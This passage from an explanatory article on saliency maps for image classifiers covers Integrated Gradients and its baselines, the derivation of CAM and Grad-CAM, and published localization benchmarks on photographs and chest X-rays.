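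Leaving out the second stretch improved the maps on a test of faithfulness. The test greys out pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-ranked pixels and the other with the lowest-ranked, and measures the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area is better. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the first stretch alone, 0.249 with the whole line and 0.157 with the second stretch alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that gradients from the flat part of the line are of low quality. In its illustration, the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gives what the paper describes as an excellent explanation.

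Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, compared the gradients at different points along the line and found that they tend to be correlated, so their irrelevant parts accumulate. Those parts would average out if they kept changing sign. In their example, the gradient stayed large from α = 0.3 onwards although the score hardly changed. Averaging would remove much more of the grain if gradients along the line were as unrelated as those in Balduzzi and colleagues' untrained 24-layer network.

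Guided Integrated Gradients addresses this by choosing a path that avoids steep slopes. At each step, it moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest slopes towards their final values. The credits still add up to the total change in the score. Choosing the path this way helps only if a pixel's slope varies across the input space. In the example with four inputs, the background pixels would get 0.1 and −0.1 on any path.

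Kapishnikov and colleagues scored each map by how well it separated an object's pixels, as marked by people, from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an Inception network on ImageNet, a simple edge detector scored 0.610, the raw gradient 0.634, Integrated Gradients 0.655 and the guided version 0.712. On photographs of retinas, however, the guided version with an unrestricted path scored 0.619, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.833. Forcing the guided path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863.

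A saliency map can match human outlines without showing what the network relied on, so another test revealed only the highlighted regions to the network and measured how quickly its confidence recovered. For the Inception network, the score improved from 0.499 with Integrated Gradients to 0.546 with the guided version that returns to the line.

In another test, they followed a path from a photograph through two random images and back to the photograph. The score ends where it started, and they argue that every pixel's credit should be zero because each such loop has a reverse that cancels it. The guided version had a squared error about four to five times smaller. But they don't describe adjusting for the size of the credits, and a path that avoids steep slopes would tend to produce smaller credits, and so a smaller error, anyway.

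*IG2* (2024) likewise attributes the noise to the parts of the straight-line path where the network's output is flat. It uses the network's gradients to construct a new path and a new baseline.

### The choice of baseline

With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for them, whatever their slopes are. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If black is encoded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

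Sundararajan and colleagues defend using a black image as the baseline because it naturally represents the absence of an object. They want the baseline to score near zero and contain no signal. An image of random noise would also work, but they think black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Shrikumar and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who should ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used several shuffled versions of the original as baselines and averaged the results.

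Averaging over baselines is also a common way to address the problem with black pixels. If a black and a white baseline are weighted equally, a black pixel can get credit because it differs from the white one. Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients to a distribution of baselines, and DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. The credits then add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the baselines.

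Kapishnikov and colleagues compared three choices for Integrated Gradients, again by agreement with human annotations:

| Baseline | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on both collections of everyday photographs, but black did best on the retinas.

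## How Grad-CAM builds its map and why it separates classes

The methods so far give every pixel its own value. Grad-CAM instead works with the cells of a late convolutional layer, where each value is one filter's response to a pattern such as an ear or a stripe. A baseline is easier to choose at this level because a ReLU output of zero usually means that the filter's pattern is absent, whereas a black pixel can be part of an object.

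Grad-CAM generalizes Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only with a particular kind of network, but there it splits the class score exactly and needs no gradients.

### Class Activation Mapping

The network has to end in global average pooling followed by a linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its mean. Let A_k(p) be the value of feature map k at cell p, Z the number of cells in a map, and w_ck the weight that connects feature map k to class c. The class score is then

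y_c = Σ_k w_ck · (1/Z) Σ_p A_k(p).

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so we can add over the feature maps first and over the cells second:

y_c = Σ_p [ (1/Z) Σ_k w_ck A_k(p) ].

The expression in brackets is cell p's contribution to the class score. CAM's map is the grid of these contributions, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues omit the factor 1/Z, which changes only the scale. They also set the linear layer's bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. With a bias, the contributions would add up to the score minus the bias.

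CAM therefore measures contribution rather than sensitivity. Each cell's share of the class score is exact, but it can't be assigned exactly to the pixels beneath that cell, because the cell's value depends on a large patch of the photograph.

VGG-16 doesn't have the required form, because three fully connected layers follow its convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues removed everything after the last convolutional layer of a VGG network and added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, followed by the pooling and the linear layer. They then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet. Its top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

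Rebuilding the network also means that the map describes the new classifier instead of the original. If the original is VGG-16, the added layer widens each cell's receptive field from 196 to 228 pixels. The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so a cell near the middle can depend on nearly all of it.

Average pooling also affects the map. Zhou and colleagues argue that it encourages a network to respond to whole objects, because every low value in a feature map pulls the mean down. With global max-pooling, only the largest value counts, so responding to the rest of the object doesn't raise the pooled value. They trained a shortened GoogLeNet both ways and used the maps to draw boxes around objects. The localization error was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with max-pooling. Part of this small gap may come from the max-pooling version's slightly higher classification error (35.6% against 35.0%).

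CAM can give different maps for different classes in the same photograph. In one example from the CAM paper, the map for "dome" covers the rounded top of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. Both maps are weighted sums of the same feature maps, and only the weights differ.

### The Grad-CAM algorithm

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps of this kind for networks that people had already trained, without rebuilding them. A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight w_ck between a feature map and a class. Grad-CAM uses an average slope in its place. For VGG-16, the steps are:

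1. Run the photograph through the network and choose a class c. Take its score y_c before the softmax.
2. Run a backward pass from y_c, starting with a signal of 1 for class c and 0 for every other class. Stop at the outputs of the last convolutional layer, after its ReLU. This layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so there are 100,352 slopes.
3. Average the slopes over the 196 cells of each feature map. The result is the channel weight, α_ck = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y_c/∂A_k(p).
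4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the 512 products at every cell.
5. Apply a ReLU to the sum: L_c(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_ck A_k(p)).
6. Enlarge the 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the nearest cells.

The backward pass is short because it ends at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues choose this layer as the best compromise between recognizing meaningful patterns and preserving where they are, since the fully connected layers above it lose the image's spatial layout.

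A channel's weight measures how sensitive the class score is to that channel's pattern. It is positive if strengthening the pattern a little at every position would, on balance, raise the score. Step 4 estimates the pattern's contribution to the score by multiplying this sensitivity by how strongly the pattern is present, just as the investment example multiplied each amount by its slope. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization of the layers above the feature maps. With fully connected layers, the estimated contributions need not add up to the score.

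These steps work for any y_c that has a gradient, not just a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about pictures. In one example, the question is what colour a fire hydrant is, and the picture shows a red hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covers the lower part, the one for "yellow" covers the cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. CAM can't be used here because the network's feature maps don't feed directly into a pooling layer and then a linear layer.

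### Why Grad-CAM and CAM agree in a pooled network

If a network does end in global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to scale and the final ReLU. In the formula for the score, each cell A_k(p) appears exactly once, multiplied by w_ck/Z. Its slope is therefore

∂y_c/∂A_k(p) = w_ck / Z.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on p, so all the cells of a feature map have the same slope. Averaging Z equal numbers returns the same number, and the channel weight is α_ck = w_ck/Z. Putting this into step 4 gives

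Σ_k α_ck A_k(p) = (1/Z) Σ_k w_ck A_k(p),

which is the share of cell p from the CAM formula. If the pooling layer added up the cells instead of averaging them, the slope would be w_ck itself. The factor disappears anyway once the software rescales the map to its own maximum.

Selvaraju and colleagues give a slightly longer proof of this and conclude that Grad-CAM generalizes CAM. They also report that on GoogLeNet, which already ends in average pooling, both methods have localization errors of 60.09% for the highest-scoring class and 49.34% for the top five. This match follows from the proof, but it may not be an independent check. Zhou and colleagues had already reported the same two figures for GoogLeNet, even though they drew their boxes around cells above 20% of the map's maximum and the Grad-CAM paper uses 15%.

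### The cat and the dog again

The small network with two patches, a cat on the left and a dog on the right, is a pooled network, so each feature is the average of a channel over the two patches. Its cat score is F₁ − 0.8 F₂ and its dog score is −0.8 F₁ + F₂. Its raw-gradient maps for the two classes were nearly identical after their signs were removed.

For Grad-CAM, Z is 2, so the channel weights are half the weights in the scores:

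| | Left patch (cat) | Right patch (dog) | Weight for cat | Weight for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum for cat | 1 | −0.8 | | |
| Weighted sum for dog | −0.8 | 1 | | |
| Grad-CAM map for cat | 1 | 0 | | |
| Grad-CAM map for dog | 0 | 1 | | |

Before the ReLU, the two cells of the cat map add up to the cat score, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so each map highlights only the animal it was computed for.

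The locations in a Grad-CAM map come from the feature maps. A channel weight is a single number for the whole grid, so it can make a feature map stronger, weaker or negative, but it can't move anything within it. Feature map 1 is zero on the right patch, so it contributes nothing there whatever its weight.

The signs of the weights make the map specific to a class. Without the signs, the cat's weights would be 0.5 and 0.4, its map would be (1, 0.8), and the dog's map would be (0.8, 1). The maps' cosine similarity would be 0.98, and the cat map would put 44% of its brightness on the dog, exactly as with the unsigned pixel gradients.

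The ReLU then sets the −0.8, which is evidence against the cat, to zero. It acts on the sum over the channels, so it zeroes a cell only if the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. A cell with contributions of 1 and −0.3 would stay in the map with a value of 0.7.

The signs of the products that Grad-CAM sums are useful, unlike those of pixel gradients, which were mixed within each patch. Each product is a channel weight times a ReLU output, which is never negative. A negative product therefore requires a negative weight, and it means that a pattern present at that cell lowers the score.

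Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant they call counterfactual explanations, which maps the negative evidence. They reverse the sign of every slope before averaging, so the map marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the small network, the weights for the cat become −0.5 and 0.4, and the map becomes (0, 0.8), which marks the dog. Setting the dog's pixels to zero raises the cat score from 0.2 to 1.

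The Grad-CAM paper also gives an example of what the signs of the weights pick out in a trained network. It uses a VGG-16 trained to recognize places and an existing method for naming the pattern that each channel of the last convolutional layer detects. For a photograph of a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights included detectors for books and shelves. The channels with the lowest weights included detectors for sky, road, water and cars. None of these are in a bookstore, so their feature maps should be nearly empty, and the negative weights would hardly affect the Grad-CAM map. They would matter in a photograph that showed a bookstore and the street outside.

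The maps for two classes can still be similar. As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, adding the same function to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change both a Grad-CAM map and a raw gradient. If we add 5(F₁ + F₂) to both scores of the small network, the cat score becomes 6F₁ + 4.2F₂ and the dog score 4.2F₁ + 6F₂. The Grad-CAM maps are now (6, 4.2) and (4.2, 6), with a cosine similarity of 0.94. All the weights are positive, so the ReLU has nothing to remove. Grad-CAM separates two classes only if they weight the feature maps differently enough, which would explain why its maps for a network's first and second guesses often overlap.

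### Why gradients at a late layer are less noisy

In a pooled network, Grad-CAM's averaging step has no noise to remove because the slopes within a feature map are all equal. The slopes are also the same for every photograph, since training has fixed the weights, so only the feature maps change from one photograph to the next.

The feature maps also change continuously with the pixels, so Grad-CAM's map in a pooled network can't jump when a unit switches on. A unit that has just switched on can abruptly change the slope, and therefore the raw-gradient map, as in the one-variable example. But its output, which Grad-CAM's map depends on, is still close to zero.

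VGG-16 has two layers of ReLUs between its last feature maps and the class scores, so the gradient of a class score with respect to those maps varies between photographs, and the channel weights can change abruptly. But these two layers contain only 8,192 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. The rest can all change the pixel gradient, but they affect the channel weights only by changing which of those 8,192 are active.

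The rule for untrained networks, by which each layer halves the correlation between the gradients at two inputs, gives a rough idea of the difference. On the way to the pixels, the backward signal crosses 15 layers of ReLUs, and on the way to the last feature maps it crosses two:

| Share of active units that stay active | Correlation after 2 layers | Correlation after 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00003 |
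| 90% | 0.81 | 0.21 |

These numbers illustrate the effect of depth but are not measurements of VGG-16, which is trained and mostly convolutional. Selvaraju and colleagues don't report how noisy the gradient is at different layers.

Stopping early also keeps the backward signal out of the convolutional layers and four of the five max-poolings. Muzellec and colleagues found that max-pooling adds fine detail to VGG-16's gradient. The signal still passes through the fifth max-pooling, which comes after the last convolutional layer. This max-pooling sends the signal to only one cell in each 2 by 2 window, so at least 147 of the 196 slopes in each feature map are zero.

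Averaging removes this unevenness. Max-pooling sends the gradient to only one of the four cells in a window, but the sum over the window is the same whichever cell receives it. In the earlier 4 by 4 example, the mean over the 16 cells is ¼ with either max-pooling or average-pooling. Grad-CAM's channel weights therefore don't depend on which cell in a window was largest, except through the value the window passes forward.

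Averaging can also reduce variation between the 49 windows. If their signals varied independently around a common value, averaging would reduce the variation by a factor of √49, or seven, rather than √196, because at most 49 of the 196 slopes carry a signal. Some of the variation is probably meaningful, though. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has separate weights for every position, so a pattern can matter more in one part of the picture than in another, and averaging discards this difference along with the noise.

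These arguments concern the channel weights. A Grad-CAM heatmap looks smooth for a simpler reason, the enlargement in step 6. Neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart, so each one-pixel step along a row changes the value by only about a sixteenth of the difference between two cells. Even 196 random numbers would turn into soft blobs. A smooth Grad-CAM map is therefore no evidence that the gradients behind it were free of noise.

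Stability under small changes to the photograph would be better evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and the dog imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the probability of "tiger cat" fell to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still covered the right animals, and they call the method fairly robust to such changes. But this is only one photograph, and a map rescaled to its own maximum wouldn't show whether the evidence for the cat had weakened.

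### What happens when a step changes

To test their design choices, Selvaraju and colleagues changed one step of the algorithm at a time and measured how well the maps located objects in ImageNet's validation photographs. They kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum intensity and drew a box around the largest connected region. A photograph counted as an error if the network's highest-scoring class was wrong or the box differed too much from the one a person had drawn.

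| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute value of each slope before averaging | 58.19% |
| Largest slope in each feature map instead of the mean | 59.96% |
| Deconvolution rule in the backward pass | 83.95% |
| Guided backpropagation rule in the backward pass | 59.14% |

The earlier version of the paper presents all six figures as results for a single crop of each photograph. The journal version repeats them, but its caption mentions ten crops. A single crop seems more likely, since the paper's main VGG-16 result, which does use ten crops, is an error of 56.51%.

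Leaving out the ReLU raised the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative values in the map, which they say indicate confusion between several classes in the photograph. This can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold at 15% of the maximum already excludes every negative value, so removing the ReLU alone would hardly change the box.

The 15 points may partly result from how the software converted a map with negative values into an image, which the paper doesn't describe. Suppose it rescaled the map so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. With a cat at 1, an empty wall at 0 and a dog at −0.8, the wall would end up at 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. That is well above the threshold, so the box for the cat would include the wall.

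Taking absolute values lowered the error by about 1.5 points, even though it removes the signs that separate the cat from the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps looked a bit worse, and they note that the test doesn't fully capture class discrimination because most ImageNet photographs show only one class. In the small network, for example, if the right patch is empty, feature map 2 is zero everywhere, and the cat's map is (1, 0) with or without signs.

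Using absolute values could even lower the localization error on such photographs, while making the map a worse account of the evidence for the class. Some patterns on a cat may count against "tiger cat" because they are more typical of another breed. These patterns darken part of the animal when the signs are kept, but brighten it when absolute values are used, so the box is more likely to cover the whole cat.

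Positive and negative fluctuations in the gradient can cancel in an average only if they keep their signs, so taking absolute values first should make the channel weights noisier, but the error fell. Using the largest slope instead of the mean removes the averaging, and the error rose by only 0.3 points. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a maximum is less robust to noise than a mean, which is reasonable, but such a small difference is weak support. On this test, most of Grad-CAM's ability to locate an object doesn't seem to depend on cancelling noise in the gradient.

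The last two versions change how the backward signal passes through the ReLUs above the feature maps. The deconvolution rule passes the signal wherever it is positive, even if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation passes it only where the signal is positive and the unit was active. The deconvolution rule raised the error to 83.95%, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that negative gradients are important for telling classes apart.

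The table doesn't support that conclusion very well. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals, and its error was slightly lower than the standard version's. The two rules differ only in whether they take account of which units were active, so that difference must explain the gap between 83.95% and 59.14%. A unit that was off contributed nothing to the score, so a rule that lets signals through it bases the channel weights partly on paths that didn't affect the photograph's score.

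Blocking negative signals inside the fully connected layers doesn't remove all negative channel weights, because the signal still passes through the weights of the first fully connected layer, which can make it negative again. The pictures in the paper suggest that the guided rule loses some class separation. Measuring how much would require repeating the comparison on photographs that contain two labelled classes and counting each map that highlights the wrong class as an error.

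## How well Grad-CAM localizes and how much is due to the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues based much of their case for Grad-CAM on localization, or how well a map's bright region matches the object. Only one of their tests against earlier methods included the raw gradient, and Grad-CAM did better in that test. But the raw-gradient map is computed at the pixels and the Grad-CAM map at the last convolutional layer, so the test can't separate the effect of Grad-CAM's formula from the effect of the layer.

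### The tests of 2016

In ImageNet's localization task, the top-1 error is the share of photographs with a wrong class or a badly placed box. The top-5 error allows five guesses, each with its own box, and counts a photograph as an error only if no guess gets both right. Selvaraju and colleagues report these results for the validation photographs of the 2015 challenge:

| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error | Bad box, among correctly classified photographs |
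|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 38% |
| Raw gradient, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 44% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% | 58% |
| CAM, rebuilt and retrained VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 36% |

(c-MWP is an earlier method that sends probabilities instead of slopes back through the network.)

A misclassified photograph counts as an error however good its map is. The last column uses the top-1 figures and leaves these photographs out. By that measure, CAM placed its boxes slightly better than Grad-CAM. CAM's total top-1 error was higher only because the rebuilt network misclassified more photographs.

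Grad-CAM's localization error was lower than the raw gradient's by 4.61 points at top-1 and 5.05 points at top-5. The two methods also differed in how they turned their maps into boxes. The raw-gradient entry used GrabCut to separate the object from the background, while the Grad-CAM entry drew a box around the largest bright region. The raw gradient might have done worse if its box had been drawn directly from the speckled pixel map. But the gap isn't large compared with the effect of other choices. Grad-CAM's own error was about three points higher in the ablation tests, probably because they used one crop of each photograph instead of ten.

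The pointing game is a looser test that takes only the brightest point of a map and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the chosen class. In the original version, the chosen class is always in the picture, so the test doesn't penalize a map that lights up when the class is absent. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes and added a reject option. If a map's maximum fell below a threshold, the method rejected the class, which counted as a hit if the class was absent. With a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

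However, the reject option partly tests classification. GoogLeNet ends in average pooling, so before the ReLU the cells of a Grad-CAM map add up to the class score, apart from any bias. A class with a low score therefore tends to have a weak map. Some of the ten-point lead may come from rejecting absent classes rather than from better localization.

Neither test checks how the network responds when part of the picture disappears. For this, Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps, which record how far the class score falls as a patch covers each part of the photograph in turn. They compared these with other maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put all positions in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The averages over 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL collection were:

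| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than the existing methods. The order of the results supports this, but all the correlations are low. A rank correlation of 0.254 means one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other.

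Some disagreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps is inevitable, because Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set large areas to zero, leaving them unranked, while covering different patches of background still changes the score by slightly different amounts. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, since covering one of two redundant cues may leave the score unchanged. The comparison didn't include raw-gradient maps, so it doesn't show that Grad-CAM is more faithful than they are.

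### Grad-CAM at earlier layers

Grad-CAM's formula can be applied at any convolutional layer, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason the method localizes well. Selvaraju and colleagues found that "tiger cat" maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 got progressively worse at shallower layers, even though the grid there is finer. They showed this only in pictures and didn't measure it. They attribute the decline to the smaller receptive fields of shallow layers, which respond only to local patterns. In a 200-layer residual network, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the network shrinks its feature maps.

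Rebuffi and colleagues measured the decline with the original pointing game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, allowing the brightest point to miss the object by up to 15 pixels. At the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3%. At most of the earlier layers, it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the photograph, which scored 69.6% because photographers tend to put large objects in the middle.

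They blame the averaging of the slopes. Suppose an early channel responds to fur, with a value of 1 on both the cat and the dog. The later layers distinguish the two animals, so the slope of the cat score with respect to this channel is 1 at the cat and −1 at the dog. Multiplying each cell's value by its own slope gives 1 at the cat and −1 at the dog, which separates the animals. Grad-CAM averages the slopes first, which gives the channel a weight of 0, so the channel no longer helps separate them.

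A channel weight can't make a feature map more specific to a class than it already is, so Grad-CAM needs feature maps that respond to one class and not to others. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's feature maps to check where such features occur. Accuracy generally rose with depth, which fits their explanation.

They also tried combining the maps from all layers with various weightings. For VGG-16, even the best combination reduced Grad-CAM's score from 86.6% to 80.6%. When they multiplied each cell by its own slope instead, the best combination raised the score from 86.4% to 86.9%.

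### Comparing methods at the same layer

Multiplying each cell by its own slope and adding up the channels is Grad-CAM without the spatial averaging and the final ReLU. Comparing it with Grad-CAM shows what the averaging contributes. Rebuffi and colleagues gave each method its best single layer, which for both of these was the last convolutional stage:

| Method | ResNet-50, all photographs | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all photographs | VGG-16, difficult |
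|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Feature map × slope, cell by cell | 90.2% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| Gradient alone | 83.9% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 66.4% |
| Centre of the photograph | 69.6% | 42.4% | 69.6% | 42.4% |

The difficult cases are photographs where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

The near-tie between the first two rows is expected for ResNet-50, which ends in average pooling, so its slopes are the same in every cell and averaging them changes nothing. VGG-16 is a better test of averaging because its slopes vary from cell to cell, and the two methods were still within half a point of each other.

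The gradient alone did clearly worse, except on the full set with VGG-16, where it tied with Grad-CAM. The tied score comes from the last convolutional layer, which is odd because the paper's pictures of VGG-16 show the gradient working well everywhere except at the end of the network. The pointing game uses only the brightest point, so a poor map may still score well. The gradient's scores also come from its best layer, which was never the pixels, so they don't measure the usual raw-gradient map.

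Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that comparing a pixel map with Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is unfair. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps as given and explains only the few layers above them, which is much easier than explaining the whole network. They therefore applied every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18.

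They joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid so that they didn't have to rely on boxes around objects. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A map's localization score is the share of its positive values that falls on the photograph of the chosen class. A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. They produced 2,000 maps with each method.

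At the pixels, none of the gradient-based methods localized well, and positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did even worse at the pixels of VGG11, with a median score below 0.25, and its maps seemed to highlight edges all over the grid. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and the cell-by-cell product localized about as well as Grad-CAM.

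The gradient alone still localized less well. On VGG11 it gave a noisy checkerboard, which Rao and colleagues trace to the max-pooling after the last convolutional layer. On ResNet18, which ends in average pooling, it was constant across the grid, so it could score only 0.25. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the follow-up study, found similar trends for Grad-CAM, the cell-by-cell product and occlusion on 3 by 3 grids.

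Grad-CAM does better in these tests because it uses a late layer and multiplies the slopes by the feature maps, which turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. Averaging the slopes helps little at the last layer and makes the results worse at earlier ones.

Averaging also has a drawback at the last layer, as a second version of the grid test shows. Rao and colleagues passed the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so that only the top left photograph could affect the score they were explaining. They also put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner. Any brightness there is an error, because that photograph cannot affect the score.

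Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs. Suppose a channel has a value of 2 on each, with a slope of 1 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. Over these two cells, the average slope is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives each photograph a brightness of 1. Multiplying each cell's value by its own slope gives 2 and 0, and this method localized almost perfectly in the experiment.

### Blurring the pixel map

A late layer also gives a coarse map, and coarseness alone may explain part of its advantage. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps of Integrated Gradients on image grids 448 pixels wide. With the widest blur, a filter 257 pixels across, the VGG11 maps localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they were computed through the whole network.

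The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores rose from 0.34 before blurring to 0.80 with a 129-pixel filter on VGG11, and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet18. So Integrated Gradients at the pixels contains much of the same location information, but the speckle hides it.

The results were less consistent for maps that multiply each pixel by its slope. Blurring helped them on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalization, which ResNet18 has and VGG11 lacks. They think batch normalization effectively randomizes the signs of the contributions because it centres a layer's inputs around zero. When they repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring no longer helped. Whether a pixel-level method seems to work can therefore depend on the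 network's architecture.

### Pets and chest X-rays

The tests so far mostly use everyday photographs and networks that are now old. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared raw-gradient maps and Grad-CAM on 11 networks, using photographs of pets, chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, and chest X-rays for detecting a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Each task had two classes. All the images were greyscale and 224 pixels wide, and came with masks that mark the animal or the diseased area.

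Their main measure is relevance rank accuracy, the share of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels the mask covers. A random ranking would score, on average, the share of the picture that the mask covers, shown in the first row below. The other rows are averages over 600 images, 200 from each of three training runs.

| Network | COVID-19, raw gradient | COVID-19, Grad-CAM | Pets, raw gradient | Pets, Grad-CAM | Pneumothorax, raw gradient | Pneumothorax, Grad-CAM |
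|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.283 | 0.258 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.290 | 0.219 | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.288 | 0.229 | 0.331 | 0.373 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.247 | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.286 | 0.253 | 0.345 | 0.411 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
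| DenseNet-121 | 0.283 | 0.221 | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.357 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.406 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.265 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.293 | 0.195 | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.320 | 0.315 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

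On the pet images, Grad-CAM scored higher than the raw gradient for all nine convolutional networks, but not for the two vision transformers. On the COVID-19 images, the raw gradient scored higher for eight of the 11 networks. One of the three networks for which Grad-CAM scored higher was the DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays, whose training didn't converge on either dataset. Grad-CAM's advantage on everyday photographs therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other images or architectures.

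Even the best score is modest. With the pretrained ResNet-50, 46% of Grad-CAM's top pixels were on the pet, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

Neither method located the pneumothorax, although the networks detected it fairly well. Their AUC, the probability that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. The average mask covers only 709 pixels, while one cell of the last 7 by 7 grid in a ResNet or DenseNet covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024. Grad-CAM therefore couldn't have outlined the diseased area. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a similar limit when their 14 by 14 maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

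But resolution can't explain why the raw gradient also did so poorly. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something other than the annotated area, such as imaging artefacts. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is the reason or whether the maps fail to show what the networks relied on.

A coarse map can still score poorly. Cedro and Chlebus also tested feature permutation, which swaps 16-by-16-pixel patches between images and measures the effect on the network's performance. Its maps are blocky, yet on the pet images it scored below Grad-CAM for all nine convolutional networks and above it for the two transformers. On the COVID-19 images, it scored above Grad-CAM for ten of the 11 networks.

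A second measure in the study, dual-polarity precision, can't be used to compare the two kinds of map. It averages the share of positive values inside the mask and the share of negative values outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its score can't exceed 0.5, while a map with random signs scores about 0.5 by chance. The raw-gradient maps all scored between 0.495 and 0.500, which implies that they kept the signs of the slopes, unlike the 2013 recipe. If the ranking also used signed slopes, it put pixels with large negative slopes last, and the table may understate how well the usual raw-gradient map would do.

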